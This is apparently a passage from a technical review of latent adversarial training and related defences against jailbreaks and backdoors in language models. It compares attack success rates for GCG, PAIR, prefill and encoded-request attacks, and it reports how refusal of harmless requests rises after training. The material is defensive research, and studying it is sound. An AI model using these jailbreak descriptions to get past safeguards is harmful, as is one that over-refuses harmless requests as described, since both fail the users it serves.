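Even a search that uses a lot of compute covers only the attacks the developer thought to run. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that there are too many possible inputs to search exhaustively, and that adversarial training often doesn't fix failures unlike the attacks used in training. It can even make those failures worse. When they trained an image classifier against small pixel changes, most of the resulting versions were less robust to 18 other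 kinds of attack than the original.

### Training against perturbed activations

Different jailbreaks can have similar effects inside a model, as Ball and colleagues found when they subtracted one jailbreak's vector and stopped many others. If many jailbreaks work through the same few internal changes, training against those changes might also protect against prompts that nobody has written yet. Casper and colleagues also argue that a failure that is hard to trigger with a prompt may be easier to trigger by changing an activation, because a model's later representations are more compressed and abstract than its input.

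To write this as an objective, split the model into two parts. Let f be the layers up to the point of the perturbation and g the layers after it. Ordinary adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( g(f(x + δ)), y ) ]

and LAT solves

min over θ of Σ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

The only difference is where δ enters. The symbols are:

- x is the input and y is the desired output, such as a refusal.
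- θ stands for the parameters of both f and g.
- δ is the perturbation, which the adversary chooses separately for each example.
- ε is the greatest length that δ may have.
- L is the training loss.

The inner maximization finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters so that the model still gives the desired output. The sum runs over the training examples.

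Without a limit, the adversary could overwrite the request entirely, and the model could learn only to refuse every request. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of values found in the current batch, to keep them out of parts of the space that the model never uses.

Many perturbed activations match no real prompt. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a search over activations can find failures that a search over prompts would miss. They use the perturbations to stand in for unfamiliar inputs, not to defend against attackers who can edit activations.

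Latent perturbations are only a rough stand-in for jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually adds tokens to a request, which can't be done by perturbing the activations of the plain request. The shift caused by a jailbreak may also be larger than ε, the limit on the perturbation's size. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to interpret the size of a perturbation or to choose the limit in a principled way.

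### Early tests of the untargeted version

The objective above is for untargeted LAT, in which the adversary only pushes the model away from the desired output. Casper and colleagues tested it on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7b-chat. They first implanted eight trojans in each model, which are hidden triggers that make the model misbehave, such as a particular patch in an image or keyword in a prompt. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data using either LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations of the activations. For the two text models, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

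LAT's results were strongest for images, where it gave the best combinations of accuracy on clean images and robustness to both the 18 unfamiliar attacks and the trojans. In the text classifier, its advantage over ordinary adversarial training was only about 1% on a combined measure of performance and robustness. In Llama 2, LAT removed trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another. Every method, including LAT, entrenched a trojan further under some settings.

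Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. Their experiments make the idea plausible but are weak evidence that it works for chat models.

### The targeted version, step by step

An untargeted adversary succeeds if the perturbed model produces gibberish, because gibberish isn't a refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a harmful answer as a target. Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻. They generated the requests with Mistral-7B, the refusals with Llama-2-7B-chat and the harmful answers with Zephyr-7B, a model fine-tuned to be helpful.

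Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and start with some perturbation δ of its activations.
2. Adjust δ by gradient descent, with the parameters fixed, to make the harmful answer more probable and the refusal less probable.
3. Keep δ in place and update the parameters to make the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable.
4. Remove δ and train on ordinary requests, so that the model stays useful.

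In step 2 the adversary minimizes

L_attack = −log P(y⁻ | f(x) + δ) − log( 1 − P(y⁺ | f(x) + δ) ), with |δ| ≤ ε

In steps 3 and 4 the model minimizes

L_model = −log P(y⁺ | f(x) + δ) − log( 1 − P(y⁻ | f(x) + δ) ) + L_benign

In untargeted LAT, the adversary maximizes the loss that the model minimizes. In targeted LAT, the adversary and the model each minimize their own loss, and the two losses are the same except that the refusal and the harmful answer are swapped.

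Sheshadri and colleagues tried two forms of L_benign. For Llama 2, they trained the model to reproduce good answers to ordinary requests from the UltraChat dataset. For Llama 3, they used the same kind of data but penalized the model when its probabilities differed from the original model's. This second form generally preserved the model's abilities better.

The adversary uses projected gradient descent. Each inner step moves δ slightly in the direction that lowers L_attack, then shortens δ to length ε if it is longer. If ε is 2 and a step produces (3, 4), which has length 5, the projection scales it back to (1.2, 1.6). In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the method with ε = 6 and 16 inner steps per update.

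In the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They had found that several evenly spaced layers usually worked better than one. They perturbed only the prompt tokens, because the adversary and the model train on different replies. They chose the limit, ε, by trying a range of values, and they report that the dataset, layers and perturbation size all affected the results.

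### Jailbreak results from 2024

Sheshadri and colleagues tested direct requests and five jailbreaks: PAIR, GCG, prefill attacks, AutoPrompt, and a combination of GCG and many-shot jailbreaking. The first three appeared above. AutoPrompt is an older, related method to GCG, and many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying.

They tested LAT only as an addition to embedding-space adversarial training, which perturbs the token embeddings and builds on refusal training. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat, averaged over three training runs per method. The first six rows are attack success rates.

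| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding-space training | Embedding-space training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Prefill | 27.7% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
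| MMLU accuracy | 46.4% | 45.6% | 44.1% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 1) | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Compute relative to refusal training | none | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

The combination with LAT matched or beat R2D2 on every attack except AutoPrompt, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Training against one attack can leave a model partly vulnerable to others. R2D2, which trains against GCG, reduced GCG's success rate to 0.7%, but PAIR, which it did not train on, still succeeded 6.5% of the time.

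It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from LAT, because embedding-space training had already stopped most of the attacks. Adding LAT lowered the success rate of PAIR by 0.5 percentage points and of prefill attacks by 1.4 points, both well within the variation between training runs. The fall for GCG, from 1.9% to 0.7%, is more convincing. One could also count embedding-space training as a form of LAT, since token embeddings are the model's earliest activations, but then the table provides little evidence that perturbing deeper layers matters.

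On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared the combination only with refusal training.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Original model | Refusal training | Embedding-space training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefill | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

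The adversary never perturbed the tokens of the reply, where a prefill attack acts. Prefill attacks still succeeded only half as often as with refusal training alone, so some of the robustness extends to a kind of attack that the perturbations did not imitate.

Llama 3's general ability declined modestly. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried the untargeted adversary on Llama 3. It reduced general ability less and gave similar or slightly worse protection against most attacks, but much worse against prefill and GCG.

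The absolute success rates in both tables depend heavily on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automated grader built on GPT-4o, and estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed. HarmBench's automated grader was far less strict, giving PAIR a 54% success rate on the original Llama 3, compared with 8.9% under StrongREJECT. The training methods compared broadly the same way under both graders, so the figures are more useful for ranking methods than for estimating how often an attack works.

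Their experiment on backdoors, another name for trojans, tests more directly whether LAT can fix a failure without an input that causes it. They took five models in which other researchers had implanted a secret phrase that triggers harmful replies. They fine-tuned each model without the phrase, using either direct preference optimization alone or direct preference optimization with LAT. A separate model then scored the safety of the replies to prompts containing the phrase. For one of the phrases, the score was −12.1 before training, −12.7 after preference optimization alone and 1.6 with LAT. For the other four phrases, the score was also much higher with LAT than with preference optimization alone. Adding LAT lowered MMLU accuracy by about one percentage point or less compared with preference optimization alone.

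A backdoor is easier to target than jailbreaks in general, since the trainers knew roughly what kind of reply it produced. Even so, the backdoor result supports the main argument for LAT better than the jailbreak tables do, because no variant without perturbations performed nearly as well.

### LAT as a baseline in 2026

By 2026, researchers mainly used LAT as a baseline for newer methods. Assogba and colleagues compared it with steering through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. Their method finds the features that change in a harmful request's tokens when a jailbreak surrounds the request, and shifts those features back while the model runs.

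The tests covered four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and 12 types of jailbreak. LAT made Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B safer than the autoencoder method did at any setting. The two methods made Llama 3.1 8B about equally safe, but LAT reduced the model's usefulness markedly more.

The comparison isn't quite even. LAT had about twice as much training data. The strength of the steering, unlike LAT's effect, can be adjusted after training. A third of the usefulness score comes from the fluency of replies to harmful requests, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse answers to ordinary users.

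In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with targeted LAT and ran seven attacks. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores before and after training, with higher scores meaning more harmful compliance. The last row gives the share of harmless OR-Bench requests the models refused. These requests closely resemble harmful ones.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
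|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 → 6.9 | 29.8 → 4.5 | 63.3 → 9.7 |
| TAP (a tree search related to PAIR) | 34.3 → 17.7 | 21.2 → 7.8 | 65.5 → 19.3 |
| AutoDAN | 38.8 → 6.9 | 3.0 → 1.1 | 74.7 → 7.4 |
| GPTFuzz (automated variation of templates) | 25.7 → 7.6 | 11.4 → 2.5 | 51.3 → 9.6 |
| FewShot (prompts written by another model) | 18.3 → 5.8 | 12.2 → 6.8 | 40.6 → 9.1 |
| Multilingual | 15.8 → 6.4 | 10.0 → 4.2 | 34.5 → 11.3 |
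| CodeChameleon (encrypted request in code) | 23.3 → 19.9 | 22.3 → 19.2 | 25.9 → 22.8 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.6% → 21.5% | 10.0% → 38.4% | 1.2% → 4.7% |

LAT lowered every attack score, most of them by a large amount. The multilingual results fit the finding that languages share a refusal mechanism, since strengthening refusal in English would then strengthen it in other languages too. The CodeChameleon score hardly changed, possibly because the adversary starts from the activations of a plain request, which may be very different from those of an encrypted one. If so, training against bounded perturbations can still miss attacks whose activations are far from those of plain requests.

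The rise in refusals is a serious drawback, especially for Llama 3, which refused almost two in five of the harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no such rise in the same model. Their harmless requests, which GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones, were probably easier to recognize as harmless than OR-Bench's. LAT also lowered scores on Chen and colleagues' measure of general academic ability by 4.3 points for Qwen, 2.0 for Llama and 1.3 for Mistral.

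These figures come from researchers proposing a competing method, and their version of LAT may differ from the original. Chen and colleagues describe LAT as adding one vector at a single layer, but Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers.

Chen and colleagues also made a comparison that was missing in 2024, training Qwen on the same refusal data with and without a latent adversary. The model trained without one learned the refusals fastest and fitted them best, but it gave substantially more harmful answers when jailbroken. The perturbations therefore seem to add protection beyond what the refusal examples provide.

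Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts that got past their own LAT-trained Llama 3, and later work confirmed that jailbreaks can still succeed against such models. All of these tests used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Why LAT's success doesn't confirm the shift account

LAT trains models to resist changes in activations, but its success doesn't by itself support the view that jailbreaks work by moving requests towards the harmless cluster, because L_attack has no term for that cluster. In standard LAT, the adversary can use any perturbation within the limit that makes the harmful answer more probable. Some variants, including refusal-feature adversarial training, do impose a direction.

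The earlier example with three coordinates shows how far the two can come apart. The plain harmful request is at (5, 1, 0), and its projection onto the harmful direction r̂ is 3.4. Suppose the later layers refuse whenever

r̂·x − 2z > 0.3

where z is the third coordinate, which might stand for the pull of an instruction. The adversary may move the request by at most 1.5 units.

| Perturbation of length 1.5 | Value of r̂·x − 2z | Result |
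|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | Refuses |
| Entirely along the acceptance direction | 1.9 | Refuses |
| Entirely along the third coordinate | 0.4 | Refuses |
| The most effective mixture | 0.05 | Complies |

The most effective mixture moves the request only 0.67 units along the acceptance direction. The request's projection onto r̂ is then 2.7, still close to the average harmful anchor's 2.8. If the later layers did not use z, the best perturbation would point straight at the harmless cluster. Training could make the model robust in either case, so we can't infer from the attack success rates afterwards which kind of perturbation the adversary had found.

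Some evidence suggests that LAT changes how models represent refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares it with supervised safety training and embedding-space training. After LAT, the first two components of a singular value decomposition explained more of the variation related to refusal. Ablating a refusal direction computed from the LAT-trained model also suppressed refusals more effectively. LAT's perturbations therefore seem to affect the refusal signal, even though the adversary wasn't given a refusal direction. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from the trained model rather than from the perturbations themselves.

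LAT also doesn't settle whether the shift is a separate mechanism or a coverage gap. It makes models refuse jailbreaks without any jailbreak prompts in the training data, which suggests that refusal depends on a step developers can strengthen directly. Supporters of the coverage position could reply, as they do to the steering experiments, that unusual activations count as inputs that training can cover.

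Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the internal mechanisms behind harmful behaviour. They say their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it, and they left the analysis of mechanisms to later work. A useful first step would be to save the perturbations the adversary finds and compare their cosine similarity to the acceptance direction with the chance baseline for the same layer and token. Repeating this at several points during training would also show whether the adversary switches to other directions once the model has learned to resist the first ones.

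## Choosing which activation shifts to train against

In latent adversarial training, an optimizer searches for the activation perturbation. A developer can also choose it directly, and the choice then reflects a hypothesis about how jailbreaks work. Training the model to refuse without one refusal signal should be enough if all jailbreaks work by lowering that signal, but if they change activations in many unrelated ways, training needs many kinds of perturbation.

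### Removing the refusal feature

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) takes the simpler view. Yu and colleagues found that four attacks all push activations against the refusal feature, so they train the model to refuse while that feature is missing. They define removal as

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂ + m₀ r̂

where r̂ is the refusal feature scaled to length 1 and m₀ is the average projection of harmless prompts onto it. This is the same reset they used to block jailbreaks, but with the harmless average in place of the harmful one. The last term matters because zero isn't a neutral value in every model. In Llama 3 8B, harmless prompts don't lie near zero along the refusal feature, and setting the projection to zero made the model noticeably worse in early tests.

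But the training step drops the last term to save time, because it helped little in preliminary experiments. In the paper's pseudocode, the step subtracts r, the difference between the mean harmful and harmless activations. The two-dimensional example shows how these operations differ for the plain harmful request.

| Operation | Result | Projection onto r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | 3.4 |
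| Set the projection to zero | (2.28, 3.04) | 0 |
| Set the projection to the harmless average | (0.52, 4.36) | −2.2 |
| Subtract r = (4, −3) | (1, 4) | −1.6 |

Subtracting r leaves the request one unit from the harmless centre at (1, 5), and the model must still refuse it. To refuse it without also refusing harmless requests, the model has to use other signs of harm. In a real model, these would lie in the thousands of dimensions that the example leaves out.

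With y⁺ as the refusal, training minimizes the average of

−p log P(y⁺ | x, feature removed) − (1 − p) log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

Yu and colleagues set p to 0.5, so the model trains on harmful requests with and without the feature about equally often. They recompute r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because fine-tuning keeps changing the activations. They remove the feature from layer 8 onwards in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The finished model runs with nothing removed.

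### Is this the worst perturbation?

Adversarial training is supposed to use the most damaging perturbation within some limit. Yu and colleagues argue that the refusal feature comes close to this. On HarmBench requests that each model refused, they perturbed the activations separately with the refusal feature and each of 99 random vectors of the same length. They ranked the 100 perturbations by how far each shifted the model from the refusal towards the harmful answer. Refusal features from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging.

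Doing more damage than random vectors is only weak evidence that the refusal feature is close to the worst direction, though. Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so even the closest of 99 evenly distributed random vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 with the worst direction. If damage is roughly proportional to that cosine, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 would usually do more damage than all 99 while still being almost perpendicular to the worst direction. Comparing the refusal feature with the kind of perturbation LAT finds by gradient descent would be more informative. The result also covers only features from the last few layers, whereas training removes features from much earlier layers too.

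### What ReFAT achieved

Yu and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary chats and 150 prompts from XSTest. They attacked the models with 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. Their most useful control is refusal training on the same data without removing the feature. Each cell gives three percentages, in order, for the original model, after refusal training and after ReFAT.

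| Test | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10.4 / 4.9 / 7.6 | 41.1 / 13.5 / 5.8 | 28.7 / 5.1 / 5.2 |
| GCG | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3 | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6 | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5 | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8 | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9 | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5 | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5 |
| Hand-written templates | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5 | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5 | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9 |
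| Refusal feature removed | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4 | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1 | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 97.2 / 96.4 / 97.6 | 92.4 / 88.4 / 88.4 | 89.2 / 88.4 / 88.7 |

ReFAT's clearest gain is against GCG. It cut the attack's success rate by half or more, while refusal training barely changed it. On Gemma, refusal training alone did just as well as ReFAT against hand-written templates.

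ReFAT trains on removal of the feature, so its success in that test is unsurprising. A Llama 3 8B model trained with LAT still gave harmful answers to 45.0% of requests once the feature was removed, although LAT's adversary can push in any direction. This may be because complete removal exceeds LAT's limit on the size of a perturbation. Against ordinary jailbreaks, LAT did better on GCG, which succeeded on 9.1% of requests compared with 13.3% for ReFAT, but worse on PAIR, which succeeded on 20.7% compared with 11.5%. Yu and colleagues used a LAT model that Sheshadri's group had released, so the training data differed as well as the method.

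ReFAT needs relatively little compute because it doesn't search for a perturbation. For every forward and backward pass in refusal training, it needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass. LAT needs 11 of each, and R2D2 needs 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes. If forward and backward passes count equally, LAT uses about nine times as much compute as ReFAT, and R2D2 about a thousand times as much.

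In the sample replies from Llama 3 with the feature removed, both the original model and the ReFAT model opened in a friendly tone, but the original then gave instructions while the ReFAT model declined. Training therefore seems to have weakened the link that many jailbreaks exploit between an agreeable opening and a harmful answer.

Yu and colleagues also show two GCG prompts that still worked, one that led the model to answer in Italian and another that led it to answer in heavy slang. They computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions and suggest using more varied ones. But removing the English refusal direction also stops refusals in other languages, so language alone may not explain why these prompts worked.

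### The cost in harmless requests

The XSTest results are weaker evidence than they look, because the 100 test prompts come from the same benchmark as 150 of the training prompts. Two other groups reproduced ReFAT and tested it on OR-Bench. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B refused 29.9% of the harmless requests after training, up from 10.0%. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, found nearly the same rise, from 10.0% to 29.2%.

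In Yi and colleagues' plots of activations, harmless requests that merely sound harmful lay among the other harmless requests before training, but between the harmless and harmful clusters afterwards. This shift suggests why a trained model might refuse them. ReFAT trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when their main sign of harm is missing, so weak signs of harm may become enough to trigger a refusal.

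How often training removes the refusal direction also matters. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) varied the probability of removing it and found that a low probability left Llama 3 8B undertrained against attacks, while a high one made it refuse too many harmless requests. The best balance came from removing a single fixed direction at all layers and adding harmful openings to the training examples. Recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, worked less well in these tests.

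### Masking some coordinates and calibrating afterwards

Yi and colleagues object that ReFAT treats every coordinate of the refusal feature as equally relevant to safety. Their method, LATPC, pairs harmful with harmless requests and subtracts the activations in each pair. It keeps the coordinates whose differences vary least from pair to pair and perturbs only those:

x′ = x − λ M ⊙ D

D is the average difference, λ sets the strength, and M contains a 1 for each coordinate kept and a 0 for each one dropped. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. Suppose two pairs differ by (4, −5) and (4, −1), so their average difference is (4, −3). Only the first coordinate is the same in both pairs, so a mask that keeps one coordinate would keep that one and, with λ = 1, subtract (4, 0).

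Low variance is an imperfect sign that a coordinate is relevant to safety, because a coordinate that hardly changes for any prompt also has low variance. The mask also seems to matter only modestly, because robustness was highest with about 80% of the coordinates included.

LATPC then tries to undo the excess refusals while the model runs. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a request is harmless but harmful-sounding:

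P = σ(w·x + b)

If P exceeds a threshold P₀ near zero, the method moves x the shortest distance that brings P down to P₀:

x̃ = x + [ (σ⁻¹(P₀) − w·x − b) / |w|² ] w

This calibration moves a request towards ordinary harmless ones, which is roughly what a jailbreak is thought to do. The classifier learns only from harmless requests, some of which sound harmful, so nothing in its training prevents it from moving a request that really is harmful.

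The table gives HarmBench attack success rates before and after the full method. The last row gives the share of 130 harmless OR-Bench requests refused.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.8% → 0.6% | 52.8% → 0.6% | 6.3% → 1.9% | 24.5% → 13.8% |
| PAIR | 62.4% → 17.0% | 85.5% → 37.7% | 68.6% → 40.3% | 84.2% → 73.6% |
| Hand-written templates | 5.2% → 0.0% | 77.4% → 14.5% | 13.2% → 1.9% | 25.8% → 11.3% |
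| GPTFuzz | 6.3% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 46.5% | 15.7% → 7.5% | 54.7% → 34.0% |
| Simple Adaptive Attacks | 91.8% → 13.8% | 94.3% → 26.4% | 24.5% → 0.0% | 88.7% → 79.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.0% → 26.2% | 22.5% → 45.0% | 13.1% → 33.1% | 28.5% → 29.7% |

The most striking result is on Llama 3, where LATPC lowered the success rate of Simple Adaptive Attacks on HarmBench requests, while ReFAT left it at 88.1%. The improvement didn't carry over to AdvBench requests, where the same trained models had rates of 63.0% with LATPC and 65.0% with ReFAT. It also depended on calibration, without which LATPC's HarmBench rate was 67.9%. Calibration is meant to reduce refusals, so it is odd that it blocked so many attacks. In Mistral, however, it raised the rate from 10.7% to 26.4%.

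Calibration reduced refusals of harmless requests by 15 to 38 percentage points in the three models tested with and without it. For Llama 3, the paper reports a final refusal rate of 26.2% in one table and 36.2% in another. Either way, the model still refused far more harmless requests than before training.

### Training against many shifts at once

ReFAT removes one feature, and targeted LAT pushes the model towards one harmful answer per request. Chen and colleagues argue that both therefore expose the model to too narrow a range of failures. A real jailbreak might produce code, a story or a reply in another language, while the simulated ones mostly produce direct compliance. Their method, target-free LAT, has no set answer to aim for:

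1. Start with 64 random directions of length 1.
2. Add each direction, scaled to a fixed strength, to every token's activation at layer 10 for a batch of eight harmful requests. Record c_k, the average change that direction k causes at layer 20.
3. Adjust the directions for ten steps to maximize the nuclear norm of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c₆₄].
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under these perturbations and to keep its answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's.

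The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it is high when the columns are long and point in different directions. Two changes of length 5 give a nuclear norm of about 7.1 if they are parallel and 10 if they are at right angles. Averaging over requests also favours changes that are consistent across requests, because those that vary partly cancel out.

This objective has no term for harm or refusal, yet the perturbations led models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. In one trace, the share of clearly harmful outputs rose from 17% to about 70% over ten rounds of measurement. A likely reason is that switching from refusal to answering is one of the largest consistent changes available. Some directions produced code, while others produced role-play or text in other languages.

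Chen and colleagues trained three models on the same data, using their own method and several others. The table lists StrongREJECT scores for each original model, then for the versions trained with ReFAT and with target-free LAT. Higher scores mean more harmful compliance.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 / 6.2 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 5.7 / 2.2 | 63.3 / 8.9 / 3.2 |
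| TAP | 34.3 / 15.1 / 11.6 | 21.2 / 9.1 / 6.3 | 65.5 / 17.6 / 11.2 |
| AutoDAN | 38.8 / 4.5 / 2.2 | 3.0 / 1.6 / 0.1 | 74.7 / 7.0 / 0.3 |
| GPTFuzz | 25.7 / 6.8 / 1.8 | 11.4 / 2.3 / 1.7 | 51.3 / 10.3 / 4.0 |
| FewShot | 18.3 / 4.8 / 1.7 | 12.2 / 8.2 / 7.5 | 40.6 / 8.1 / 3.2 |
| Multilingual | 15.8 / 5.9 / 3.7 | 10.0 / 4.6 / 3.5 | 34.5 / 10.7 / 6.2 |
| CodeChameleon | 23.3 / 18.9 / 6.3 | 22.3 / 18.7 / 8.3 | 25.9 / 22.3 / 8.9 |
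| Harmless requests refused | 5.6% / 16.7% / 12.5% | 10.0% / 29.9% / 19.5% | 1.2% / 3.6% / 4.2% |

ReFAT already stops most GCG and AutoDAN attacks, so target-free LAT has little room to improve on it there. The gain is larger against CodeChameleon. Its score stayed between 18.7 and 22.8 with ReFAT, targeted LAT and two other methods, but fell below 9 in every model with target-free LAT.

One of those two other methods widens the range of prompts instead of the range of perturbations. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to training sets that cover the possible prompts poorly, and use a diffusion language model to generate more varied prompts. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, this method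 did better than targeted LAT against GCG in all three models, but CodeChameleon's score was still between 19.0 and 21.4.

Chen and colleagues attribute their method's robustness to the diversity of its perturbations. To test this, they trained one version of Qwen with 512 directions and another with only the 64 most dissimilar of those, and the two were equally robust. Both were more robust than a version trained with targeted LAT, which uses one direction at a time. Diversity is therefore a plausible cause, but they didn't train a version with 64 similar directions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of number. They also acknowledge that adding vectors only reaches activations near those of a plain request, and that real jailbreaks may change activations in more complicated ways.

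### Simulating activations outside the observed range

The same group used a similar search in a defence that leaves the model's weights alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, train a small separate network that steers activations while the model runs. The "support" in the title is the range of activations in the training examples. The network assigns each activation x a height f(x), and the defence moves x uphill in several small steps:

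x ← x + η ∇f(x)

Here η is the step size and ∇f(x) is the direction in which f rises fastest. Training makes f high for requests the model refuses and flat around ordinary requests, so ordinary requests barely move. It makes f steep around simulated jailbreaks, so they move quickly towards refusal. To simulate a jailbreak, the method adds a vector to the activation of a refused request. It searches for vectors that have large, consistent effects on later layers and shift the activation to where f is still too flat to correct it. The network then learns to correct these shifts, and the search repeats.

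The tests covered GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, PAIR, TAP and FewShot on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The defence reduced StrongREJECT scores, which had been as high as 74.7 without it, to between 1.4 and 7.1 for every attack and model. Refusals of harmless OR-Bench requests rose from 7.4% to 16.6% in Llama, from 1.7% to 20.7% in Mistral and from 4.6% to 23.3% in Qwen.

Attackers who can optimize against the defence do somewhat better. On Mistral, GCG's score rose from 7.1 to 12.6 when it searched with the steering on, and to 15.5 when it also targeted points where f was flat. The undefended model's score was 63.3.

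These figures aren't comparable with those for target-free LAT, even though both papers come from the same group and use many of the same attacks. For example, *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that Mistral trained with targeted LAT refused 32.3% of harmless OR-Bench requests, while *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* reports 4.7%.

### Tying refusal to harmfulness

In HARC, Chua and colleagues try to make the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, so that either one leads to refusal, without training against any perturbation. The method is based on the finding that the two signals are partly separate, so a jailbreak can suppress one and leave the other.

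They also looked at activations while the model was writing its answer. With PAIR, the harmfulness signal was low at the end of the prompt but high once the model had started to produce harmful text. HARC therefore trains on signals from both the prompt and the answer. For the prompt, it uses two cosines:

p_harm = cos(activation at the last instruction token, harmfulness direction)

p_ref = cos(activation at the last prompt token, refusal direction)

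For a harmful request, it minimizes

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which reaches zero when both cosines are at least m. For a harmless request, it minimizes max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalizes either signal for being positive. The same losses apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, with directions computed there. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to stay close to the original model on harmless ones.

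The loss has a separate term for each cosine and doesn't link the two signals directly, so any link has to develop during training. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar in the layers they trained.

They compared HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. Each cell gives the percentage for the original model, then refusal training, then HARC.

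| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0 / 4.7 / 6.0 | 74.8 / 15.7 / 14.0 |
| Persuasion | 65.5 / 3.7 / 1.0 | 72.8 / 27.5 / 4.0 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 24.5 / 9.0 / 1.0 | 63.7 / 9.0 / 1.0 |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code) | 35.0 / 45.5 / 29.0 | 41.7 / 50.5 / 34.0 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.9 / 23.9 / 3.5 | 9.1 / 33.9 / 2.6 |
| Harmless CoCoNot prompts refused | 7.4 / 27.5 / 8.1 | 9.4 / 40.9 / 4.2 |

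HARC did no better than refusal training against PAIR on Llama, and only slightly better on Qwen. Its clearest advantage is that models trained with it refused far fewer harmless requests. Part of this advantage may come from the term that keeps the model close to the original, which the refusal-training baseline lacked.

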